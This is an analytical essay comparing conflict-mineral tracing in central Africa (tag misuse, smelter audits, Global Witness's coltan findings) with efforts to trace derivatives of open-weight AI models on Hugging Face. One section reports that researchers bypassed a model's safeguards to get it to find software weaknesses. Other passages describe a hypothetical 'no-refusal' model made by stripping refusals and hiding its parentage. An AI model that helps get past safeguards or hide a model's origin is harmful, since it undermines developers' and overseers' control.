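Defenders of the law also point to changes at the mines. In 2014 the Enough Project, which had lobbied for Section 1502, reported that armed groups and the army were no longer present at 67 per cent of the 3T mines it surveyed. According to another account, armed groups' profits from these minerals fell by 65 per cent. Parker and colleagues cite both claims and accept that militias probably earned less from 3T mining.

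However, Parker and colleagues' figures weaken the first claim. Before the law, 34 per cent of the 213 mapped 3T mines in the zone had an armed group, so about 66 per cent had none. The two surveys covered different mines, so armed groups may have left many of those the Enough Project visited, but the 67 per cent figure doesn't measure how much changed. Armed groups that did leave had other sources of money, and UN investigators found some of them trading in charcoal, cannabis and palm oil.

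The loss of livelihoods is the least disputed finding. Even the law's supporters accepted that miners had suffered, but they thought a greater good justified it. The increase in violence around gold mines is also fairly well supported, since it appears in studies that use different maps, end dates and methods, though only weakly in the work of Baik and colleagues. The studies disagree about whether violence around 3T mines fell or stayed much the same over the longer term. The rise in infant deaths is plausible but rests on one small group of villages, and the 143 per cent figure should always be quoted with the 43.

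### An AI company that cut off everyone

In June 2026 Anthropic also had to sort people it couldn't easily tell apart. It had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of cybersecurity partners.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either version. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it would turn both off for all customers.

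The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses. Anthropic replied that less capable models, already available to the public, could find the same weaknesses.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that American customers also lost access because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. To comply, Anthropic had to cut off people the order didn't cover, much as buyers had stopped buying from mines that no armed group controlled.

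The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

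By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing. The settlement didn't require Anthropic to sort its customers by nationality, because the government had dropped the restriction.

So this kind of over-compliance can happen in AI. But the June order prohibited access, while Section 1502 only requires a report, so the episode is weaker evidence of how developers would respond to a duty to trace derivatives. The incentives also differed. Anthropic had customers to win back and could negotiate with the government that had issued the order. A buyer of Congolese tin lost little by staying away, and the miners had no comparable way to bring buyers back.

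A hosted service also differs from an open-weight model because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Northlake, the fictional developer of Heron, could withdraw only by keeping the weights of its next model private. People who already use Heron would keep it, and the loss would fall on those waiting for its successor.

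Northlake might find it easier to keep its next model private than Anthropic found the shutdown. If Northlake earns nothing when a stranger downloads Heron, it would lose no sales by withholding the next model, although it would give up some influence and some free improvements by outsiders. In this respect it would be closer to the buyers of Congolese tin than Anthropic was.

Most of the people and firms that such a decision would hurt have done nothing harmful. The firm that adapted Heron for clinics could pay to use a hosted model instead, but patients' notes might then have to leave the clinics' computers, and the firm would have less freedom to change the model. Researchers who study how models work internally need the weights. Hobbyists who compress models to run on cheap laptops would get no new models to compress. A large company could more easily train its own model or negotiate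 private access.

Someone who wants a model that never refuses could keep modifying Heron, or could move to another developer that still publishes weights and doesn't try to trace them, just as some armed groups moved to gold. How far any of this happened would depend on how lawmakers wrote the duty. If Northlake had to make a reasonable search and report honestly what it couldn't find, it would have little reason to stop publishing, but if it had to account for every derivative, it could comply only by never releasing the weights.

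## How mineral tags and smelter audits were gamed

Buyers who kept sourcing minerals from central Africa came to rely on numbered tags for sacks of ore and on audits of smelters. A new war has tested both. In April 2024 M23, an armed group that Rwanda's army supports, captured the coltan mines around Rubaya in eastern Congo, which supply about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. The most detailed account of where the ore went is Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda’s smuggled coltan?* (2026). The campaign group investigated for a year, interviewed more than 70 people and compared customs records from several sources. One of its researchers posed as a trader from Rubaya and offered coltan to exporters.

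### From the mine to the capacitor

One source told Global Witness that traders who buy coltan at Rubaya pay M23 $4 a kilo and the Rwandan government $3, and have to show the receipt for M23's share at roadblocks and at the border. Swissinfo's *UN experts warn Congo’s conflict minerals slipping into global market* (2025) cites a UN estimate that M23 earned at least $800,000 a month by taxing the production and trade of 120 tonnes of coltan.

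Smugglers used to carry ore into Rwanda across lightly guarded stretches of the border. After M23 took the border city of Goma in January 2025, much of the ore went through the main crossing in full view of Rwandan officials. Global Witness saw officials there recording coltan from Congo.

Rwandan law requires companies to trace minerals before they export them. Until early 2025, all the major coltan exporters belonged to ITSCI, a tracing programme that mineral companies helped to create around 2010. An official from Rwanda's mining board is supposed to put a tag with a unique number on each sack. ITSCI supplies the tags every two weeks, in quantities based on how much ore each mine could plausibly produce. But nothing links a tag to the ore in the sack, so a tag meant for a Rwandan mine can be used on a sack of Congolese coltan.

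Four traders told Global Witness that Rubaya coltan they had sold to ITSCI members received ITSCI tags. One said the exporter's staff came and attached them, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another trader picked up tags in Kibumba, a Congolese border town. Another smuggler said he could call the mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. ITSCI denies that state officials get unlimited tags but accepts that misuse remains possible. It reported 184 incidents involving misused tags or implausible quantities in 2025, and put 44 of them in its highest risk class.

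Exporters in Kigali often mix the smuggled ore with Rwandan ore. The coltan then travels to a port in Tanzania or Kenya. Most exporters sell it to trading companies in places such as the United Arab Emirates or Hong Kong, which resell it to smelters. Global Witness found that many of these trading companies share owners or directors with the exporters, and suspects that they exist mainly to hide the supply chain.

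The smelter uses heat and acid to turn the ore, usually a mixture from several places, into tantalum powder or wire that no longer shows where the ore came from. A capacitor maker buys the powder, and an electronics company buys the capacitors. Neither can test whether the tantalum came from Rubaya, so they rely on the checks made at the smelter.

### What the smelter audit covers

That check is usually the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP), which the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) runs. An RMAP auditor examines how the smelter assesses its suppliers. If the smelter buys from high-risk sources, it has to judge whether the mines could have produced the ore, and the auditor reviews that judgement. The auditor also reviews the trading links between the mining company and the smelter.

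The smelter audit doesn't establish where the ore came from. According to a disclaimer in the RMAP standard, which ITSCI quotes in its reply to Global Witness, the process does not "determine that material at the auditee is conflict-free". Audits under the American disclosure rule had a similar limit.

Buyers often read more into an audit pass than it shows. When Global Witness asked Samsung about tantalum from one Chinese smelter, Samsung replied that it had no concerns and pointed to the smelter's audit. Ulba, a smelter in Kazakhstan, cited its place on the list of approved smelters as evidence that its due diligence worked. In 2025 the European Union recognised RMAP under its conflict minerals regulation, so importers can now use the scheme to show they have met their legal duties. RMI says it has made significant efforts to explain the limits of its audits.

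Apple told Global Witness that it had ordered its suppliers to have their smelters suspend purchases from Congo and Rwanda because it feared that industry certification was no longer adequate.

### Eight smelters, eight passes

Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of the coltan Rwanda exported between January 2023 and September 2025. Six are in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand. All eight passed RMAP assessments in 2024 and 2025. Global Witness thinks at least four of them probably processed ore from Rubaya.

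| Smelter | Basis for the suspicion | Smelter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Jiujiang Tanbre, China | The trading company Traxys shipped it ore from the exporter African Panther; it also bought from the exporter Sunrise Metal | Denies any link to conflict |
| Ningxia Orient, China | Bought from Sunrise Metal | Denies any link to conflict |
| Jiujiang Jinxin, China | Bought from Sunrise Metal, and received ore from a trading company that buys from the exporter Boss Mining | Denies any link to conflict |
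| Ulba, Kazakhstan | Bought from East Rise, a trading company that the United States later sanctioned over conflict minerals | Confirms the purchases but denies any link to conflict |

The evidence against Jiujiang Tanbre is the strongest of these four cases. Five traders told Global Witness they had sold Rubaya coltan to African Panther, which sold almost exclusively to Traxys. Traxys strongly denies buying Congolese ore. It says its coltan had a different mineral make-up and that it traced the ore to particular Rwandan mines.

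The case against Ningxia Orient depends on Sunrise Metal, and no trader told Global Witness that they had sold Rubaya ore to Sunrise. When the undercover researcher offered some, Sunrise offered to buy it and help get it across the border. That suggests Sunrise was willing to buy smuggled ore, and probably had some practice at it, but it isn't evidence of a particular purchase. Global Witness lists Sunrise among the exporters for which it has "direct evidence", but elsewhere in the report it only suspects the company.

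Ulba says it stopped buying from the region in May 2024, weeks after M23 captured the mines. Other armed groups were raiding Rubaya in 2023, so Ulba's earlier purchases could have financed a militia.

Two of the eight passes may have been correct. The Thai smelter, Taniobis, says it stopped buying from Congo and Rwanda at the end of 2023, and the audit of one Chinese smelter didn't cover any of the time that M23 held the mines.

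RMI rejects the claim that its audits can't ensure that smelters are conflict-free. It says ore can take a long time to reach a smelter, so auditors might not review ore shipped in 2024 or 2025 until 2026. It says at least one shipment spent more than twelve months in a warehouse, but it wouldn't identify the shipment, citing confidentiality. RMI also objects that many of the data points predate the escalation of the war.

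Delays like this could explain why a careful auditor missed something, but they also mean that the latest audit a smelter passed may cover only ore mined before M23 arrived, which is a problem for a company buying tantalum now. RMI also cites delays to explain two audit reports indicating that Jiujiang Jinxin and another Chinese smelter, Ximei, did not source from high-risk areas. But Global Witness's trade data show both smelters buying Rwandan coltan in the period the auditors assessed.

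ITSCI's main objection is that Global Witness hasn't linked any specific shipment to conflict financing. This is true, and it matters most for the smelters. If an exporter buys from both Rubaya and Rwandan mines, any one of its shipments could be entirely Rwandan, so a smelter that received a single shipment might have done nothing wrong, but one that bought from the exporter for two years is less likely to have avoided Rubaya ore altogether.

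Outsiders would struggle to produce the evidence that ITSCI wants. Global Witness asked ITSCI for data on each mine's output and each supplier's sales, but ITSCI refused, citing confidentiality.

### What the export figures add

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on smugglers' testimony. The table shows Rwanda's coltan exports in tonnes, using figures from Global Witness and ITSCI.

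| Year | Rwanda's official exports | Exports traced by ITSCI | Imports from Rwanda recorded by other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,070 | 2,021 | not given |
| 2024 | 2,384 | 2,354 | over 2,900 |
| 2025 | 2,743 | 2,038 | 3,264 |

In 2024 all but about 30 tonnes of Rwanda's official exports had ITSCI tags. If those exports included more than 30 tonnes of smuggled coltan, some of it must have been tagged.

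It very likely did include more. According to Swissinfo, Rwanda officially produced 350 tonnes of tantalum in 2024 and exported an estimated 715 tonnes (these figures presumably count the metal in the ore). UN experts said in July 2025 that Rwandan authorities had inflated production figures to conceal the smuggling. Rwanda's government spokesperson responded that the experts' report misrepresented the country's security concerns, according to Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking*. In the same article, the owner of Boss Mining, which the experts had named as a buyer of Rubaya coltan, says all its purchases complied with international guidelines.

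The amount of smuggling is less certain. UN experts put it at more than 120 tonnes a month between May and October 2024. ITSCI doubts this, since the amount it tagged rose by only about 300 tonnes over the whole year. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already high before M23 took the mines, so the rise would reflect only part of the smuggling. In 2024, importing countries recorded roughly 500 tonnes more than Rwanda reported exporting, so some ore may have left without appearing in Rwanda's export figures.

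ITSCI has a stronger case for 2025. It traced 2,038 of the 3,264 tonnes that importers recorded, or 62 per cent. Its total fell by 13 per cent while Rwanda's exports grew, so the growth must have come through other channels. (ITSCI puts the growth in official exports at 212 tonnes, less than the figures in the table imply.) The ore that ITSCI did tag could still include smuggled coltan.

The latest official account is the final report of the UN Group of Experts on the DRC, sent to the Security Council with the *5 June 2026 letter from the Group of Experts* (2026). According to ITSCI's statement on the report, the experts found that Rwanda's tin ore exports grew by 58 per cent in 2025, from 4,859 to 7,700 tonnes. ITSCI traced only 3,326 tonnes of tin ore that year. Part of the gap may be metal from a Rwandan smelter outside the programme. ITSCI also says that the UN experts and others found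 an overall increase in the fraudulent movement of minerals into Rwanda in 2025, and that its own risk information is consistent with this. It complains that the experts left out information it had given them.

ITSCI, the UN experts and Global Witness all think that smuggling has grown, but ITSCI and Global Witness disagree about how much of the ore passed through ITSCI.

### Leaving one scheme for another

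ITSCI has suspended six Rwandan exporters for failing to show that they were doing due diligence. It has also recorded serious incidents against others and sent them formal letters. But some exporters, or companies that look closely connected to them, carried on under another scheme.

ITSCI suspended Sunrise Metal in April 2025. At the same time, a new company, Better Off Equipment & Solutions, began exporting to three of Sunrise's former customers. Its corporate documents listed the same address as Sunrise's, and it had signed up with Better Mining, a rival tracing scheme run by SLR Consulting. In November ITSCI suspended another exporter, Philbert Trading Minerals, which started working with Better Mining that month.

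Two smugglers told Global Witness that they regularly sold Rubaya coltan to Philbert, probably before and after it switched. Better Mining denies tagging any coltan connected to the conflict and says Global Witness hasn't proved otherwise. Better Mining hadn't decided whether to accept Sunrise, which had applied to join.

ITSCI complains that Global Witness scrutinised it more harshly than its competitors, and the complaint has some merit. ITSCI publishes its members' names and summaries of incidents, and Global Witness used those summaries as evidence against it. Better Mining publishes neither its members' names nor the risks it finds, so outsiders have much less to criticise. This gives exporters that want to avoid attention a reason to prefer Better Mining.

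Suspension can also be brief. ITSCI suspended African Panther in March 2025 and readmitted it three months later. Global Witness asked why and got no answer. Traxys had started buying from two other Rwandan exporters within seven weeks of the suspension. It says it had signed those contracts beforehand and stopped buying tantalum from Rwanda in May 2025.

Global Witness now advises companies not to buy Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless the companies themselves check its origin and grade before export. ITSCI calls this blanket disengagement. That objection deserves weight because of what the 2011 boycott did to mining communities, but Global Witness isn't asking for a complete ban, since it allows purchases of ore that buyers have checked.

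### Comparing a mine's sales with its output

Comparing a mine's capacity with the exports tagged to it can reveal misused tags. If a mine can produce 10 tonnes of coltan a month but its name is on 24 tonnes of exports that month, at least 14 tonnes came from somewhere else.

The difficulty is getting all 24 tonnes into one calculation. Suppose that three smelters each buy 8 tonnes under the mine's name. Each smelter's auditor compares 8 with 10 and finds nothing wrong. If C is the most that the mine can produce and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three purchases, each auditor tests only whether one purchase is below C. The test that matters is

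s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≤ C

According to Global Witness, smelters and their auditors usually don't know who else buys from a mine, or how much. A mine with n buyers could therefore sell almost n times its real capacity and still pass every separate check. Better-trained auditors wouldn't solve this, because the missing numbers are in other companies' files.

ITSCI can add up the tags it issues for each mine, and says it makes plausibility checks of this kind. It won't publish the data, arguing that the OECD guidance protects commercial confidentiality. But ITSCI can't calculate the total when a mining company uses two tracing schemes, because each scheme has records only of its own tags. In 2025 it stopped supplying tags to several companies that used two schemes, until they agreed to better controls. Rwanda's government is in the best position to compile the total, but it doesn't publish output for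 individual mines.

Even a failed check doesn't always have consequences. ITSCI accepted an exporter called Space Mining in 2024, although it had judged the estimated supply from three of the company's four suppliers to be well above their recorded production. It suspended Space Mining in October 2025, after the company had started working with Better Mining.

### A test of the ore itself

Germany spent millions of dollars developing a test that doesn't depend on tags or sales records. The "analytical fingerprint" uses the geochemical composition of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore to check where it came from, and has to be done before smelting. An inspector could take a sample from a sack with a Rwandan tag and have a laboratory check whether the ore matches the mine named on the tag.

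An expert involved told Global Witness that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply the test. As a result, Global Witness says, nobody has ever used it for its intended purpose. Rwanda questions the test's reliability, but Global Witness says specialists broadly accept it as precise. An independent trial on sacks of known origin could help settle the disagreement. The UN experts' July 2025 report called for independent geological checks on Rwanda's mineral exports.

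Some traders use chemical evidence to defend themselves. Halcyon, a trading company in the United Arab Emirates, cites "geo-fingerprinting" to deny that it bought Rubaya coltan in 2023, and Traxys makes a similar argument about mineral make-up. Their results may be correct, but when a trader chooses the samples and keeps the results private, others still have to take its word, which the test was meant to make unnecessary.

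The tantalum content, or grade, of coltan is a cruder clue, but checking it costs almost nothing extra because exporters usually have a laboratory measure it already. Rwandan coltan typically has a much lower grade than the richest Congolese ore. Global Witness saw one result of more than 41 per cent from a laboratory company that had worked in Rwanda for 20 years, and thinks it should have raised suspicion. The company said it couldn't comment. A high grade doesn't prove that ore is Congolese, but inspectors could use it to choose which sacks to test first.

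### Who pays the auditor

The best experiment on auditors' incentives is a two-year trial at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors could also earn more for accuracy.

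Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). Repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

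The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much came from the repeat measurements. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands, provides some evidence on payment alone. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and also when they had visited the factory before. The study wasn't an experiment, so factories that paid for their own audits might have differed in other ways.

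Neither study covers minerals. The Gujarat auditors also had an easier task than an RMAP auditor, because they could measure pollution directly in a factory's chimney. They still got it wrong when the factory was their customer. Tracing schemes have a related conflict of interest, because the companies they police are also their members. Global Witness wants ITSCI to separate its members' interests from its due diligence work. ITSCI answers that an independent non-profit organisation has run the programme since 1 May 2026. That change is too recent to judge its effect.

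### When a certificate stops carrying information

A pass is informative only to the extent that clean suppliers are more likely to get one than dirty suppliers. In odds form, the rule is

odds of being clean after a pass = odds before × (chance that a clean supplier passes ÷ chance that a dirty one passes)

Suppose a buyer thinks that half of all smelters are clean. If 95 per cent of clean smelters and 30 per cent of dirty ones pass an audit, a pass raises the chance that a smelter is clean from 50 to 76 per cent. If 95 per cent of dirty smelters pass too, the chance stays at 50 per cent and the audit doesn't help the buyer choose, however thorough it looks.

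Dirty suppliers will pass checks easily when the evidence inspected costs less to fake than the fake is worth. A tag or a purchase record is cheap to produce, but new ore with the right chemistry would be very hard to make. Splitting the records among several checkers also makes it easier to pass, because a supplier can give each checker a story that fits the records it sees. If suppliers can also choose their checker, or move to another scheme after a suspension, strict checkers lose business to lenient ones.

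A buyer that only has to report on its due diligence, as under the American rule, may also be content with a passed audit and have no reason to pay for a stricter one.

Random retesting by someone with no stake in the result can counter much of this, as the Gujarat trial suggests, provided there is still something to test. Models have an advantage over tantalum here, because anyone who has the file can still examine it. But the labels on model hubs are weaker than ITSCI's tags, because the uploader usually writes the model's description and can easily open a new account. The anonymous account behind Kestrel didn't need a false label because it could simply delete the description.

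## What the public record shows about model derivatives

Northlake's search for models made from Heron would probably start on Hugging Face, where each model has a page called a repository. The uploader can fill in fields there, including the base model, how the new model was made from it (as a fine-tune, quantized copy, merge or adapter) and the licence. The uploader can also write a model card, which describes in free text what the model does, what data went into it and what can go wrong.

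Hugging Face turns the fields into tags that software can read. If the clinical software firm filled in its page properly, one tag would begin "base_model:finetune:" and end with Heron's name. A researcher can use these tags to link each model to its parent and build a family tree. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did this for the whole hub in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Their tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite's 18 direct children are five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies, and only two of the fine-tunes have descendants. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

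All of this depends on what uploaders enter. The base-model field is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA*, a report on a tool for testing model ancestry. Hugging Face would publish the clinical firm's model even if the firm left the field blank.

Software generates much of the existing record. About 30 per cent of derivatives have model cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and popular merging tools usually list a model's parents in the card. The person who merged the clinical model with the no-refusal model may therefore have documented both parents without trying to. The anonymous account had to delete that list to make Kestrel look like an original model.

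### How many models have no recorded parent

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. They don't explain how they counted, but the figure fits earlier counts. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models in the hub's own listings in 2025. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reported more than 100,000 new models a month. The July 2026 total includes original models, abandoned experiments and duplicates, so it isn't a count of derivatives.

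Bin Adil and Aamir also report that over 60 per cent of models on the hub document no parent, and they credit this figure to Horwitz and colleagues. Horwitz and colleagues mostly use it for the share of models with no documentation at all. They report separately that fewer than 30 per cent of models name a parent.

Horwitz and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers for the 60 per cent figure, including *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024). That study concluded that most models are documented too poorly to show where they came from. Laufer and colleagues later found cards for 67 per cent of models, so only a third had none. But they counted every card, including one of 11 characters, and a stricter test of documentation in the earlier work might explain part of the difference.

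In the newer paper, Horwitz and colleagues grouped 1.3 million models by the base-model fields in their metadata and filled in missing entries for the 800 largest groups by hand. After they removed every model with no recorded parent or child, about 400,000 remained. Each of the other 900,000 could be a model trained from scratch, for which a blank field is correct, or a derivative whose maker didn't name the parent. The metadata doesn't distinguish the two, so it doesn't show what share of derivatives have an unnamed parent.

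Some of the parent models that uploaders name are no longer on the hub. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 parents they identified were missing. One was Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model whose deletion left 3,038 broken references. They also found models labeled "quantized" that weren't, and quantized models without the label.

Hugging Face has asked volunteers to propose corrections to the metadata. Mistakes that remain can spread into research, because some researchers treat the declared parents as correct when they test methods for detecting ancestry. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did so in *Witness Overlap* and acknowledge that their results depend on the declared parents. Bin Adil and Aamir instead tested their tool on 15 models whose parentage the publishing organisations had confirmed in their own documents, which is a more reliable but very small test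 set.

### Who builds on whom

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Because the metadata often omits a model's origin, they paid trained annotators to research 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads.

Researchers describe a growing layer of intermediaries that quantize, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models. The largest is lmstudio-community, a group that publishes compressed copies for people to run on their own computers. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, its copies received 16.4 per cent of downloads. Models on the pages of DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind some of the most popular open-weight models, received 9.6 per cent.

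Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with descendants, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. A developer that looks only at its own model's page can therefore miss most of the demand for that model. If Northlake posted a safety warning on Heron's page, people who got Heron from an intermediary might never see it.

The trees also differ by type of model. In a set of 314,000 models, Horwitz and colleagues found that over 96 per cent of vision models were one step from the original, compared with 55 per cent of language models. More than 5 per cent of the language models were at least five steps away. Of the quantized copies, 99.4 per cent had no derivatives of their own. Northlake could reasonably spend most of its search for further derivatives on fine-tunes and merges, although most people may run the quantized copies.

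Information about training data has become scarcer too. Models that disclosed their training data received 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Even a hospital that traced Kestrel back to its original developer might not learn what data the model was trained on.

### How licence terms disappear

A model's licence can forbid certain uses and require anyone who modifies the model to pass on the same terms. Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels in 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, and found that the labels differed in 15 per cent of pairs.

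Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, which allow almost any use. The licence for Google's Gemma models bars some uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the terms. When the label on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, two permissive licences with no such rules. Whoever modified the model may have had no right to give that permission, and someone who downloads the derivative can't tell from its label that any restriction ever applied.

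Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. But carelessness would produce the same pattern, since Apache 2.0 and MIT are the familiar choices, and the labels don't show why developers chose them. Some of the license changes may also be lawful, for example if the parent model's owner agreed to them. On the other hand, the study could only cover modifiers who had named the parent model, and they are probably more careful than the rest.

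Licence terms are easily lost when a model is fine-tuned, as a set of speech models for Central Kurdish illustrates. Their makers fine-tuned F5-TTS, which has MIT-licensed code but weights restricted to non-commercial use, on audiobooks whose terms banned derivative works. According to *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), neither the model card nor the dataset card mentions where these restrictions came from. A company that checked only the code licence could easily conclude that it could sell a product based on the models.

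More licence terms are lost when programmers put models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) compares the types of licence on models with those on projects that use them on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

| Type of licence on the model | Applications with the same type |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft (derivatives must keep the same terms) | 25.3% |
| Share-alike (a similar rule, mostly for data and text) | 1.7% |
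| Machine-learning licence with limits on use | 0.4% |

These figures probably overstate the number of violations. An application's licence covers its own code, and a programmer can put an MIT licence on code that loads a restricted model without claiming to relicense the model. But a user who reads only the application's licence won't learn about the model's restrictions. Licences written to prevent harmful uses are also the ones that almost never reappear in applications.

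The public record can also lose the fact that a licence is unknown. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traces 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In 91,067 of them (39 per cent), an item with an unknown licence was followed by one with a definite licence. The paper also cites a finding that only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the metadata, so the metadata does not reveal most such chains.

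Even permissive licences usually require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 3.2 per cent of 4,077 models labelled as permissive came with both. One small model used in 907 applications had no licence text, so the makers of those applications had none to pass on. These omissions are minor compared with a missing ban on harmful use, but they mean that people who want to comply often can't.

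Laufer and colleagues found that a child model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. The shorter card needn't matter if it links to the parent's, but without that link, a warning about the parent's weaknesses may be lost after one generation.

Licences also define "derivative" differently from engineers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the term can cover fine-tunes, a model's outputs, and models distilled from those outputs. Wren, the start-up's distilled model, contains none of Heron's weights but might still count as a derivative under some licences. The base-model field wasn't designed to record that relationship.

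### What signatures and bills of materials prove

A cryptographic signature can fix one weakness of the hub's labels, which is that anyone can copy or alter them. To sign Heron, Northlake first computes a hash, a short number that depends on every byte of the file. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way of making a second file with the same one. Northlake then combines the hash with a private key that only it holds:

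signature = Sign(private key, Hash(Heron))

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of Northlake's private key signed this file and nobody has changed it since. This is stronger than the tags on sacks of Congolese ore, which a smuggler can attach to any sack, because Heron's signature fails the check on any other file.

For the same reason, the signature doesn't carry over to derivatives. Fine-tuning, merging and quantizing all change the bytes, so anyone who modifies the model has to sign the new file with a different key. The anonymous account could validly sign Kestrel. That signature would prove that the holder of the account's key signed the file, but it wouldn't identify the person, the model's parents or the training that removed its refusals.

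A bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a product. For a model, it can include the parent models with their hashes, the training datasets, the software and the licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, both have sections for AI models. Signing the list proves who issued it and that nobody has edited it since. If the clinical firm listed Heron and later denied having used it, the signed list would contradict the denial.

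The list can still be false or incomplete when its author signs it. How much an outsider can check depends on how the modifier made the model:

- Quantizing and merging are fixed calculations. Someone with the parents, the software and the exact settings can repeat the work and should get the same file. This would confirm the parents on the list.
- Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat. It requires the training data, which may be confidential (patients' notes, for example), and small differences in how processors round and add numbers can change the final weights.
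- A service that trains models for customers could sign a statement that it loaded one file and produced another. The hospital would then have to trust the service instead of the modifier.

None of this helps with a model whose maker supplies no list. Kestrel is an easy case because the anonymous account didn't change the weights, so its hash would match that of the merge it came from, if the merge was still online for comparison. Even a tiny change to one weight would make the hashes differ.

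A hub could require signed lists for every upload, but uploaders would still supply the contents. Horwitz and colleagues think that forcing people to document their models is "doomed to fail", comparing it to documenting code, which everyone recommends but few do. That seems too pessimistic for lists that software fills in automatically, as merging tools already do when they record parent models. But such rules would catch careless modifiers far more often than dishonest ones, and they would not cover the millions of models already online.

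### Models that never appear on a hub

Many derivatives have no public page. A company can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on its own data and use the result internally, or let customers use it only through an app or website. People can also share modified models by file transfer or on a disk.

In November 2026, two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) describes how a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. The report is openly a case against Chinese AI, and its comparison with Huawei's telephone equipment is a political argument, but the same problem would arise with a model from any country.

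The committees examined three companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses they found. Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

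Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one, according to Bot Mutiny. Alibaba therefore had no invoice or contract that would reveal what Airbnb had built. The committees learned the details through document requests and private briefings. A model developer like Northlake has no comparable way to make someone it has no dealings with disclose such details.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

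Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2, in March 2026. Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but the launch announcement didn't mention this. Customers could use Composer 2 only through Cursor's product, so outsiders had no weights to examine.

Accounts differ on who discovered that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's own employees. The clue seems to have been an internal model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", which *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* reproduces. If the identifier hadn't mentioned Kimi, outsiders might have had to infer the parent model from Composer 2's answers.

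Cursor confirmed the connection within days. In a post quoted by Dataconomy, co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have named Kimi in the announcement. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor chose it after comparing candidates in internal tests. The company then trained it further on a large collection of code and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on realistic programming tasks.

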